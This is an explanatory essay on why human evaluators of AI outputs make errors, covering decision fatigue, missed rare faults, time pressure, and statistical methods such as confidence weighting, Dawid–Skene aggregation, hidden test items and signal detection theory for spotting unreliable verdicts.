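An evaluator who judges an answer well at the start of her shift may judge the same answer badly six hours later, or when she has thirty seconds left to decide. Her expertise, the answer and the question are the same, so any consistent difference comes from her state. At least five states could cause such a decline, and they would lead to different errors, though people often call every such decline "fatigue".

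| State | How it might affect judgment | Error it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness | Alertness drops and attention briefly lapses | Misses at scattered moments |
| Decision fatigue, a decline over a run of decisions | Thinking feels harder, so the evaluator gathers less information | A drift towards her default answer |
| Loss of attention to rare events | She stops expecting faults, so she searches less or thinks about something else | Misses |
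| Time pressure | She has to answer before she has enough evidence | Both misses and false alarms |
| Low motivation | A right answer gains her nothing, so she makes little effort | Guesses, or whichever answer is easiest to give |

A miss is a faulty output that the evaluator passes, and a false alarm is a sound one that she flags. Her default answer depends on the job. Drifting towards the default will lead an evaluator who usually approves outputs to miss more faults, and a safety reviewer who flags anything doubtful to raise more false alarms.

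Sleepiness can spoil a judgment even when the evaluator is trying hard. The other four states can also change how much checking seems worthwhile. Suppose that she checks an output only if:

chance that it is faulty × value to her of catching a fault > effort of checking

Decision fatigue makes checking an output take more effort, and time pressure makes the time for it harder to spare. Evaluators also have less reason to check when catching a fault matters little to them or when faults are rare. They don't weigh these factors deliberately, but all four can lead to less careful checking, so they are hard to tell apart. An evaluator who approves everything may be tired, hurried, bored or used to good outputs.

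### The parole rulings

In the best-known study of decision fatigue, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on prisoners' requests, mostly for parole. A late-morning snack and a lunch break divided each judge's day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after each break.

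Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had worn the judges down, so they increasingly left things as they were by refusing. Refusing did seem easier, as unfavourable rulings took 5.21 minutes on average, compared with 7.37 for favourable ones, and the written verdicts were about half as long. The number of cases a judge had heard also predicted refusals better than the minutes elapsed, which may mean that deciding was more tiring than sitting in court. But cases and minutes rose together, so the data can't separate their effects well.

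The argument assumes that cases at the end of a session were no weaker than those at the start. Danziger and colleagues said that the order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and that the lawyers couldn't see how earlier cases had gone. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disputed this after interviewing people involved in the hearings. They reported that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they accounted for legal representation, but they didn't say whether it was as steep.

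Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a decline could appear even if the cases came in random order and the judge never tired. He simulated a judge who makes no mistakes but won't start a case that would run past her break. Favourable rulings take longer, so she is more likely to postpone them. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases in his example would still fit, against 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases were favourable, the share among those she could still start would be:

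(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%

The case she postpones comes first after the break, which helps produce the jump back up.

The simulation shows that the pattern can arise without fatigue, but the real judges may not have worked this way, because they would have needed some idea of how long the next case would take. Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew no details in advance. Glöckner answers that they could have guessed from the amount of paperwork. When he simulated a judge with no foresight, the drop was only about 15%, and it appeared only when he made successive rulings slightly similar and left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues did in their graph.

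Glöckner also thought the drop was suspiciously large. Twenty-three laboratories tried to reproduce an effect of mental exhaustion with 2,142 participants and found almost none. A day in court may be more exhausting than a laboratory task, but it would have to be far more exhausting to explain a fall from 65% to nearly zero.

There is evidence for decision fatigue besides the disputed parole study. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* reports the effect among credit officers at a bank, where an electronic system assigned the applications and the officers couldn't choose their order.

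Even if the judges did tire, there were no known correct rulings to compare theirs with, so the tired judges may have been too harsh or the fresh ones too lenient.

### Tired and fresh nurses at the same hour

Many studies use the time of day as a measure of fatigue. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be misleading. Nurses on a Swedish medical advice line rated how urgently each caller needed to see someone in person. They gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight.

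Tiredness may not explain the nurses' caution, because the callers may have changed too. Someone with a mild rash can wait until morning, but someone with chest pain will call at midnight. Many clinics also close in the evening, and the night shift had mostly different nurses. A developer who compared evaluators' morning and evening verdicts on live chatbot conversations would have the same problem if people ask different questions in the evening.

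Andersson and colleagues therefore compared nurses who were working at the same time. In the afternoon, nurses near the end of the morning shift had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those who had just started the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Incoming calls went to nurses in a practically random order, so tired and fresh nurses heard similar problems. The same nurses also worked both kinds of shift on different days.

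Andersson and colleagues expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent and to more often give their usual rating for that type of complaint. Across 9,648 calls, tired nurses' ratings were 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale and their odds of giving their usual rating were 7% higher, but both differences could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of busy runs of calls just before and just after a break, both differences were slightly in the opposite direction, so breaks had no visible benefit for these ratings.

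The researchers chose their predictions and methods before they saw the data. This matters because decision fatigue can seem to explain almost any result. Earlier researchers blamed it both when doctors prescribed more antibiotics later in the day and when surgeons recommended fewer operations. If researchers can decide afterwards which answer was the easy one, they can attribute a change in either direction to fatigue.

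Andersson and colleagues report that their data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the effect they predicted. That figure overstates their case because the alternative they tested against "no effect" included unrealistically large effects. For urgency, it gave about two-thirds of its weight to shifts of more than four points, which are impossible on a five-point scale. Data reflecting a small, realistic effect would also have been unlikely under that alternative. Their estimate of the effect's size is more informative. Tired nurses probably rated calls between zero and 0.15 points higher, which is consistent with a small effect but not with one nearly as large as the fall in the parole rulings. Andersson and colleagues also mention an unpublished replication of the parole study that found a weaker effect.

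Their study didn't measure accuracy. If tired nurses had overrated some calls and underrated others, the average might have stayed the same. The nurses also had software that guided them through the symptoms, which may have protected them from lapses that an evaluator without such help would make. Nobody asked the nurses how tired they felt, so the study compares amounts of work rather than levels of fatigue. Because it compared people in the afternoon, it provides little evidence about sleepiness.

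Random ordering makes early and late items similar on average, so a difference in verdicts is unlikely to come from the items. But random ordering isn't enough if evaluators can choose when to stop. Glöckner's simulated judge received her cases in random order and still produced a false decline. To measure fatigue, a developer would need to shuffle the items and fix how many each evaluator judges before a break. Some items with known answers would show whether the evaluators became less accurate or just changed their verdicts.

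### A session of judging AI-assisted writing

Research on decision fatigue comes mostly from fields other than AI evaluation. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including 13 on healthcare, 5 on finance and 2 on courts. None of the settings it lists involves judging AI outputs.

Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, looked for signs of fatigue in people judging AI-assisted writing. Twenty-one people with access to the same chatbot wrote short opinion pieces about remote work. Tabach warned 12 of them that an AI detector would scan their work. Then 251 evaluators compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". They chose the unwarned writer's piece 45.9% of the time early in their sessions, 45.7% in the middle and 46.0% late. Tabach concludes there was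 no clear fatigue effect.

These percentages show that evaluators' slight preference for the warned writers' work stayed constant. They don't measure accuracy, because most writers in both groups had copied the chatbot's text almost word for word, so most pairs had no right answer.

The sessions were also very short. Evaluators judged about eight pairs on average, so the "late" part of a typical session was its last two or three pairs. They could leave at any time, and only 76 of the 315 sessions reached the end. If bored or tired people left, those who remained would look steadier than the group as a whole. We can infer little from this result about evaluators who label for several hours.

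One warned writer never used the chatbot, and evaluators picked their two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Pairing such pieces with copied chatbot text would create questions with known answers. A longer study could use these questions to test whether evaluators get worse over time.

### Rare faults

Someone checking an AI system for dangerous behaviour may read hundreds of harmless outputs before a harmful one appears. AISI warns that auditors could see a stream of outputs that is "nearly all fine", which makes it hard to keep paying attention. Airport screeners and radiologists have the same problem. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, breast screening in North America finds cancer in three or four of every 1,000 women.

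In older vigilance experiments, people watched for brief signals, which they could miss by looking away for a moment. A radiologist can study an image for as long as she likes, and an auditor can do the same with a log, but people still miss rare targets, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005. In a mock baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of bags as when they appeared in 50%.

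In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer didn't become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases together, so half the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal screening than in the review. The review differed in other ways too, since nobody's treatment depended on it, but the images were the same.

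Researchers have proposed several explanations. People may become more reluctant to report a target because they think one is unlikely. This can be reasonable. To keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible, an evaluator should flag an output only if:

(chance of seeing this evidence if faulty ÷ chance of seeing it if sound) > (share sound ÷ share faulty) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

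If half the outputs are faulty and a miss does as much harm as a false alarm, a safety auditor should flag anything that looks more like a faulty output than a sound one. If only 2% are faulty, she should flag an output only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one. But if a miss also does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, she should flag as readily as when half the outputs were faulty. If she demands stronger evidence because faults are rare, she may be minimising the number of her mistakes when she should be minimising the harm they do.

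People may also stop looking too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that radiologists never looked directly at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed. People who rarely find anything learn to inspect less and answer faster.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, suggest another reason. Sixty people each completed 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the searches for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered. The researchers could predict much better whether someone would find a T if they knew whether that person's mind had wandered. Adding how rare the Ts were didn't reliably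 improve the predictions further.

This result needs some caution because nobody can randomly assign mind wandering. A person who suspects she just missed a T may also be more willing to admit that she wasn't concentrating. Dewis and colleagues withheld feedback on answers to reduce this problem. The task was also much duller than most evaluation work, and targets appeared in 10% of searches, which is more often than cancers appear in screening.

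The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If auditors' minds wander at different moments, their misses are mostly random and a second auditor will catch many of them. If both auditors are reluctant to flag anything because they expect the system to be safe, they will tend to pass the same doubtful outputs.

Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one method helped people find more of the rare targets. It added short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also produced more false alarms.

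### When 2% of outputs are faulty

Suppose that 2% of a system's outputs are faulty, and that an evaluator catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, her verdicts would be:

| | 20 faulty outputs | 980 sound outputs |
|---|---|---|
| She flags | 14 | 49 |
| She passes | 6 | 931 |

Only 14 of her 63 flags are correct, or 22%. Sound outputs outnumber faulty ones 49 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than right ones. If half the outputs were faulty and her error rates stayed the same, 93% of her flags would be correct.

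Overall, 94.5% of her verdicts are right, though an evaluator who passed everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

Now suppose she gets used to seeing sound outputs and becomes more reluctant to flag any output. She catches only 40% of the faulty ones, but wrongly flags just 1% of the sound ones. About 45% of her flags are now correct, and her overall accuracy rises to 97.8%. She misses 12 faulty outputs instead of 6, even though both figures have improved.

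A second evaluator with the original rates of 70% and 5% could recheck the outputs that the first evaluator passed. If their mistakes were independent, she would find about four of the six missed faults. She would also flag about 47 more sound outputs, and the share of all flags that were correct would fall to 16%. This may be worthwhile if each fault is dangerous and someone has time to investigate every flag. If nobody has time, correct flags may be overlooked among the false ones.

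### Whether more time helps

In Tabach's experiment, evaluators who took longer were less likely to choose the unwarned writer's piece. Evaluators chose it 51.6% of the time in the fastest quarter of judgments, close to what random clicking would produce, and between 43% and 45% of the time in the slower three-quarters. The website didn't let them choose for the first 10 seconds, and the fastest quarter of judgments took less than 10.6 seconds, so these evaluators answered almost as soon as they could.

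The evaluators who answered quickly probably weren't reading carefully, but they chose their own pace, so this doesn't show that a time limit would have the same effect. Someone who doesn't care about the task may guess immediately, and giving her another minute won't make her read. Low motivation could also explain why so few of the crowd workers who checked hotel descriptions for Schmidtová and colleagues passed the attention checks.

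Slow answers can also be a sign of difficult items. In the following invented example, an evaluator is more accurate on every kind of item when she takes her time, but she mostly takes her time on the hard ones.

| | Quick judgments | Slow judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 80 items, 90% right | 20 items, 95% right |
| Hard items | 20 items, 50% right | 80 items, 60% right |
| All items | 82% right | 67% right |

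A developer who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that slow judgments were worse and might impose a time limit, which would make this evaluator less accurate. To find out whether time helps, the developer would have to randomly assign evaluators different amounts of time for the same items.

Time also helps only if people use it to check. In Dewis and colleagues' study, people whose minds had wandered took longer to decide that no target was present. Evaluators who give up too soon answer faster, so unusually quick or slow answers may be warning signs.

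AISI leaves open whether more time for reflection would improve training, since evaluators who spend longer on each item judge fewer items. It also cites research suggesting that people should make very easy and very hard choices quickly. More thought is unlikely to change an easy answer or settle a nearly hopeless question, so it should help most with items of moderate difficulty.

Suppose an evaluator is right 80% of the time if she spends 30 seconds on an item, but 72% if she spends 10. For the same total time, a developer could have three people spend 10 seconds each and take a majority vote. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 81% of the time, about as often as one careful evaluator. But hurried people may all rely on the same surface features. Their mistakes would then coincide, and the developer would do better to give one person the full 30 seconds.

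## Detecting unreliable judgments without knowing the right answer

Developers who know the right answers can count how often hurried evaluators make the same mistake. In ordinary use, they have only the evaluators' verdicts and whatever they recorded with them, such as how sure each evaluator was and how long the judgment took. They can use these records as signs of error, but they first have to test whether the records predict errors on items with known answers, then assume that the same relationship holds for the other items.

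Most of these signs pick up doubt or disagreement. They are therefore weakest where evaluators are wrong together and feel sure of themselves.

### Confidence

A developer can use evaluators' stated confidence to weight their verdicts. Suppose one evaluator is 90% sure that an answer is correct, while five others are each 60% sure that it is wrong. If all six are well calibrated and make independent mistakes, and the answer was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, the developer can multiply their odds. The first evaluator gives odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is correct. The other five together give odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, that it is wrong. The combined odds slightly favor the answer being correct, although a majority vote would call it wrong.

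Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested whether pairs of people can combine their confidence in this way. Each partner saw two very brief displays and decided alone which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the others. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. Bahrami and colleagues then compared each person's sensitivity, meaning how well they could detect small differences in contrast, with the pair's.

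The model that fitted best assumes that partners tell each other only how confident they are. Each person's confidence reflects how far the evidence stands out from the noise in their own perception. Adding two such reports adds the sensitivities, but it also combines two sources of noise, which makes the total noise √2 times as large:

pair's sensitivity = (sensitivity of one partner + sensitivity of the other) / √2

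Two equally sensitive partners should therefore be about 1.4 times as sensitive together as alone. If one partner is less than about 0.4 times as sensitive as the other, the pair should do worse than its better member. The results matched both predictions. In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar partners outperformed their better members. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to some people's displays, and most pairs with very unequal partners did worse than the better partner alone.

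Two further experiments tested the effects of talking and feedback separately. Pairs who could talk outperformed their better member even when they never learned the right answer, but pairs who learned the right answer after each round and could tell each other only their choices did not. This is encouraging for AI evaluation, where feedback is usually missing, and AISI suggests trying similar techniques to combine evaluators' verdicts.

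Comparing two people's confidence may show whose answer to trust even if they never talk. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, gave the same kind of task to 38 people working alone, then grouped them into 19 pairs for the analysis. For each item he took the more confident partner's answer, after adjusting for some people's tendency to give higher ratings. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the more accurate partner. *Does interaction matter?* reports that this rule is as accurate as discussion when partners are about equally reliable, but less accurate when they aren't, because people who talk can take into account how credible each other's confidence is.

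Koriat then reanalysed experiments with harder cases. People judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and many of the pairs were chosen because they fool most people.

| Share of right answers | Better partner | More confident partner | Less confident partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items most people get right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Items most people get wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

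On the items that fool most people, choosing the more confident answer was worse than always following the same partner, whichever partner that was. Koriat proposes that people consider a sample of the cues that come to mind and feel confident if most of them point to the same answer. People largely share the same cues, so they feel most confident in the popular answer, whether or not it is right. He had found the same pattern with general-knowledge questions in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008). If two people disagree about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, the more confident one is more likely to be right, but that person is more likely to be wrong if the question is whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

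Multiplying odds makes this worse. If the same misleading cue makes three evaluators each 90% sure of the same wrong answer, multiplying their odds gives 729 to 1 in its favour. The developer has then counted one piece of evidence three times.

Evaluators can also feel confident when there is no right answer. In Tabach's experiment, most pairs of opinion pieces contained two texts copied from a chatbot. Evaluators overall judged the warned writer's piece to be the human one about 54% of the time, but those who rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 did so 57% to 58% of the time. A few pairs included a piece written without AI, so some of that confidence may have been justified. In the other pairs, the confidence can only have reflected a preference that the evaluators shared.

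A developer who could recognize misleading items could trust the less confident evaluator on them. According to the British Psychological Society, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig raised this possibility in response to Koriat's results and asked whether any cues identify such items in advance. The experiments don't answer his question, since Koriat sorted the items by looking up the right answers.

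### Response time and repeated judgments

People tend to answer quickly when one answer comes to mind and slowly when the evidence conflicts, so a slow verdict can be a sign of doubt that the evaluator didn't report. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied millions of chess moves in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* and found that players who spent longer on a move were more likely to blunder. This was true even among players facing the same position, so hard positions alone can't explain it. Players who saw the right move probably played it quickly.

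Fast judgments can be unreliable. An evaluator who finds "ten cents" obvious will accept that wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem in a second or two, and the quickest evaluators in Tabach's experiment were probably not reading at all. Very short times are still useful for catching unread items. At 250 words a minute, a 600-word answer takes almost two and a half minutes to read, so someone who judges it in 20 seconds hasn't read it properly. An evaluator who takes longer than the minimum reading time could have read the answer, but may not have.

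A developer can also ask the same evaluator to judge an item again later. If her two yes-or-no verdicts differ, one of them must be wrong, which gives a lower limit on her errors:

average error rate ≥ share of repeated items on which her verdict changes / 2

If an evaluator judges the same items twice and changes her mind on 20% of them, at least 10% of her verdicts are wrong. We can calculate this minimum without an answer key, but her true error rate can be much higher because the minimum doesn't count mistakes she repeats.

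In another of Koriat's studies, people judged the lines and shapes twice, a week apart. One person's two answers correlated at 0.63, while the answers of two different people correlated at 0.02. On items that most people got right, taking the more confident of a person's two answers raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5%. On the misleading items, accuracy stayed at about a quarter. Asking someone else is therefore a better check than asking the same evaluator again, unless both people rely on the same misleading cue.

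### Agreement and the Dawid–Skene method

If evaluators make independent mistakes, their agreement is evidence that they are right, and a developer can use it to work out who is more accurate. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the true answers. They developed the method with patients' medical records in mind, and people now use it widely for data from crowd workers.

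The difficulty is circular. With the true answers, a developer could easily calculate each evaluator's error rates, and with the error rates, he could estimate the true answers. The method starts with a guess and improves each in turn:

1. Treat the majority verdict on each item as its true answer for now.
2. Make an error table for each evaluator. For sound and faulty outputs separately, it gives the share she marked sound and the share she marked faulty.
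3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability that each item is faulty, giving more weight to evaluators who seem to make fewer mistakes.
4. Remake the tables with these probabilities. An item that is 80% likely to be faulty now counts as 0.8 of a faulty item and 0.2 of a sound one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

For three evaluators A, B and C, the calculation in step 3 is:

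P(faulty | verdicts) ∝ share of items that are faulty × P(A's verdict | faulty) × P(B's verdict | faulty) × P(C's verdict | faulty)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". The developer calculates the same product for "sound" and scales the two results so they add up to 100%. Multiplying the evaluators' probabilities is correct only if their errors are independent given the true answer, an assumption that *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) states explicitly.

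Suppose the three evaluators judge 1,000 outputs, half of them faulty, and each evaluator errs equally often on sound and faulty ones. Each evaluator's table then reduces to one number, her accuracy. A is right 90% of the time and B and C 70%, but the developer doesn't know this and sees only how often each pattern of verdicts occurs. The first column of numbers gives the expected counts if the evaluators err independently. The second gives them if B and C share a false cue, such as length.

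| Verdicts | Independent errors | B and C share a cue |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 450 | 610 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 130 | 290 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 210 | 50 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 210 | 50 |

When errors are independent, A agrees with each of the others on 660 items, while B and C agree on only 580. This suggests A is the most accurate, and the method gradually reaches the same result.

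| Round | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C | Probability that A is right when she disagrees with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| 2 | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| 3 | 85% | 73% | 45% |
| 7 | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 62% |

From the seventh round on, the method uses A's verdict instead of the majority's when all the others disagree with her. Its final answers are right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for majority voting. In this example the developer would do just as well by always following A, but without the method he wouldn't have known to follow her. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and here it takes dozens of rounds to get close to the final figures.

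Now suppose that B and C judge partly by length. Each is still right on 700 of the 1,000 items, but they are now both wrong on 250 of them, up from 90. Each still agrees with A on 660 items. The only agreement count that changes is the one between B and C, which is now 900.

The method estimates that B and C are 95% accurate and that A is 68% accurate. When A disagrees with both, the method gives B and C's answer a 99% probability of being right, but A is right on 225 of those 290 items. The method's final answers are right 74% of the time, while its probabilities imply about 97%. The developer would have got much more accurate answers from A alone, but if he used these estimates to choose staff, he would dismiss her.

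Collecting more verdicts from these three people wouldn't reveal the mistake, because independent evaluators with accuracies of 68%, 95% and 95% would produce the same counts. Adding more evaluators might show that B and C agree with each other much more than with anyone else. But if most of the panel judged by length, A would stand out instead.

The opposite answers can also fit the verdicts equally well. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that swapping the two labels, along with every evaluator's error rates, leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. In the example, accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30% would fit the first column just as well as 90%, 70% and 70%. To choose between them, the developer has to assume that at least one particular evaluator does better than chance. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it would have been false for the lines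 and shapes that fooled most of Koriat's participants.

Dawid–Skene can help a great deal when its assumptions roughly hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve evaluators of varying quality and collected three verdicts on each item. When the evaluators' error rates differed between the two categories, Dawid–Skene recovered 88% of the true answers, compared with 79% for majority voting. It did better because it estimates a separate error rate for each category, which majority voting can't do.

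Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, study what happens when evaluators' errors are linked. Their evaluators are AI models, which may share training data and ways of failing. In one example with three evaluators, a method that assumes independence gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, even with each evaluator's correct error rates. They also prove that in some cases where every evaluator does better than chance, such a method keeps getting a fixed share of answers wrong however many evaluators are added, while a method that models the links correctly makes almost no mistakes. Their method estimates the links between pairs of evaluators and did better than standard methods on three real datasets.

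Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested how far the probabilities from such methods can be trusted. Across 39 datasets with human verdicts and known answers, Dawid–Skene was overconfident, and majority voting was underconfident when its vote share was read as a probability. The vote share can understate the majority's chance of being right. If ten independent evaluators are each right 70% of the time and split six to four, the majority is right about 84% of the time, not 60%. Shared mistakes would make Dawid–Skene overconfident, as they do in the example, but so could poor estimates of the error tables.

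The gap between a method's stated probability and its actual accuracy depends on who is judging. On 800 sentence pairs with ten human verdicts each, the gap averaged 16.9 percentage points for majority voting and 6.8 for Dawid–Skene. When AI models judged the same pairs, the gaps were 1.5 and 8.9 points. One possible reason is that the AI models had more mistakes in common, so each extra vote added less information.

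Singer and colleagues reduced these errors by averaging the probabilities from several methods and then rescaling them. Across the 39 datasets, this cut the average gap for majority voting from 12.0 points to 8.5. But the correction requires some items with known answers, which they used to choose the amount of rescaling.

### Hidden test items

Developers usually get some ground truth by mixing items with known answers into the evaluators' ordinary work without saying which they are. In the shared-cue example, A would get about 90 of 100 such items right and B and C about 70 each, which would expose the method's mistake. This works only if the items include cases where length misleads. If the developer used only short wrong answers and long right ones, B and C would look excellent.

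Items with undisputed answers also tend to be easier than those that need human judgment. If an evaluator is right on 95% of clear items and 65% of unclear ones, and all the hidden test items are clear, she will score about 95% on the test regardless of her accuracy on the rest of her work. Evaluators may also recognize test items that stand out or are repeated, and take more care over them.

One day of test items tells a developer little about an evaluator. If an evaluator judges 400 items a day and 5% of them are tests, she sees 20 tests. If her true accuracy is 80%, her score on those 20 will typically be off by about nine percentage points, so the developer couldn't tell whether a low score came from worse judgment than usual or from chance. Over ten days, with 200 test items, the typical error falls to about three points. That is precise enough to compare evaluators, but ten days is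 too long to catch fatigue while it is happening. To study fatigue, the developer would have to combine many evaluators' results from the same part of their shifts.

Test items can also change the behaviour they measure. Suppose that 2% of ordinary outputs are faulty, and that a developer replaces 50 out of every 1,000 with test items, half of them faulty. An evaluator then sees 44 faulty outputs per 1,000 instead of 20. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so she may catch a larger share of faults during the test than she would without it. Evans and colleagues avoided this in their breast-screening study by spreading 50 cancers over nine months, but a developer who does the same must wait longer for results.

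### Sensitivity and the threshold for "faulty"

When an evaluator starts to flag fewer outputs, she may have become worse at telling sound outputs from faulty ones, or she may just want stronger evidence before she flags anything. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each output gives her an impression of how faulty it is. Faulty outputs seem worse on average, but some sound outputs seem worse than some faulty ones. She flags an output if her impression of how faulty it is exceeds her threshold.

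Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, one can calculate it from the share of faulty outputs she flags (hits) and the share of sound outputs she flags (false alarms):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A threshold of 0 lies halfway between the two groups, and a higher one means she is more reluctant to flag.

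The first two rows of this table use the invented evaluator from the discussion of rare faults, who became more reluctant to flag faults as she got used to sound outputs. The third row describes a different kind of decline.

| | Faulty outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| After many sound outputs | 40% | 1% | 2.07 | 1.29 |
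| If she could no longer tell them apart as well | 50% | 13% | 1.13 | 0.56 |

In the second row, she misses twice as many faults as before but can still tell faulty outputs from sound ones almost as well. If the developer showed her one of each and asked which was faulty, the theory predicts that she would be right 93% of the time, compared with 94% at first. In the third row, her threshold hasn't moved, but she would be right only 79% of the time.

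A change in an evaluator's state or in how her task is framed can move only her threshold, because it can change what she expects or which mistake she most wants to avoid without changing what she sees in the output. Telling her to flag anything doubtful lowers her threshold, and a long run of sound outputs may raise it. The one method that helped Wolfe and colleagues' participants find more rare targets also produced more false alarms, as a lower threshold would. A developer may be able to correct a shifted threshold with new instructions, or avoid the problem by asking evaluators to choose between pairs of outputs. Neither will restore lost sensitivity, which calls for a rest, more time or a different evaluator.

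Framing doesn't always work this way. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the "human" label raised ratings of flawed comments but hardly changed those of sound ones. Greater leniency alone should have raised both, so the label seems to have lowered people's sensitivity to the difference.

A developer can't calculate d′ from verdicts alone. The hypothetical evaluator's flags fall from 63 to about 18 per 1,000 outputs as she becomes more reluctant to flag, but they would also fall if the AI system improved. The developer needs enough test items known to be sound and enough known to be faulty. If there are only ten faulty items and she flags them all, z(100%) is infinite and the formula gives no usable answer.

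### Predicting errors in chess

A developer who knew which verdicts were likely to be wrong could check those first. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared how well a chess player's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the position predict mistakes.

Anderson and colleagues chose chess because computers have solved every position with six or fewer pieces. For each move, anyone can look up whether it leads to a win, a draw or a loss if both sides then play perfectly. The researchers defined a blunder as a move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They examined 24.6 million moves by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by top players in international tournaments.

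Their main measure of difficulty was the share of available moves that are blunders. A player who picked moves at random would blunder exactly that often. Real players do better, and a simple formula roughly describes by how much:

chance of a blunder = b / (c − (c − 1) × b)

Here b is the share of moves that are blunders, and c is how many times more likely the player is to choose any given good move than any given blunder. The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. By this formula, when half the moves are blunders, amateurs blunder 6% of the time and top players 1%. When 90% are blunders, amateurs blunder 38% of the time and top players 8%, so a top player in such a position is more likely to blunder than an amateur in a position where half the moves are blunders.

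To compare the predictors, Anderson and colleagues took 600,000 amateur moves, half of them blunders, and trained a model to say which were which.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| Time the player had left | 53% |
| Ratings of the player and opponent | 55% |
| Share of moves that are blunders | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

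Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty did not improve the model's predictions. But skill still mattered when the position stayed the same. For 25 common positions, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with an average accuracy of 62%. In a few positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and the researchers couldn't explain this as a deliberate strategy.

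About 720 visitors to chess forums saw pairs of positions, along with the players' ratings and remaining time, and guessed which position the player had blundered in. They were right 69% of the time, while the model was right 79% of the time on the same kind of pairs.

The finding about difficulty is a useful reason not to blame every bad verdict on the evaluator's lack of skill. But the measure of difficulty doesn't work for judging text. Anderson and colleagues looked up the right answers to count how many moves were blunders, so their measure isn't a reliability condition. It also wouldn't distinguish one item from another in most evaluations. When an evaluator marks answers as correct or incorrect, one of the two options is always wrong, so the share of wrong options is always 50%.

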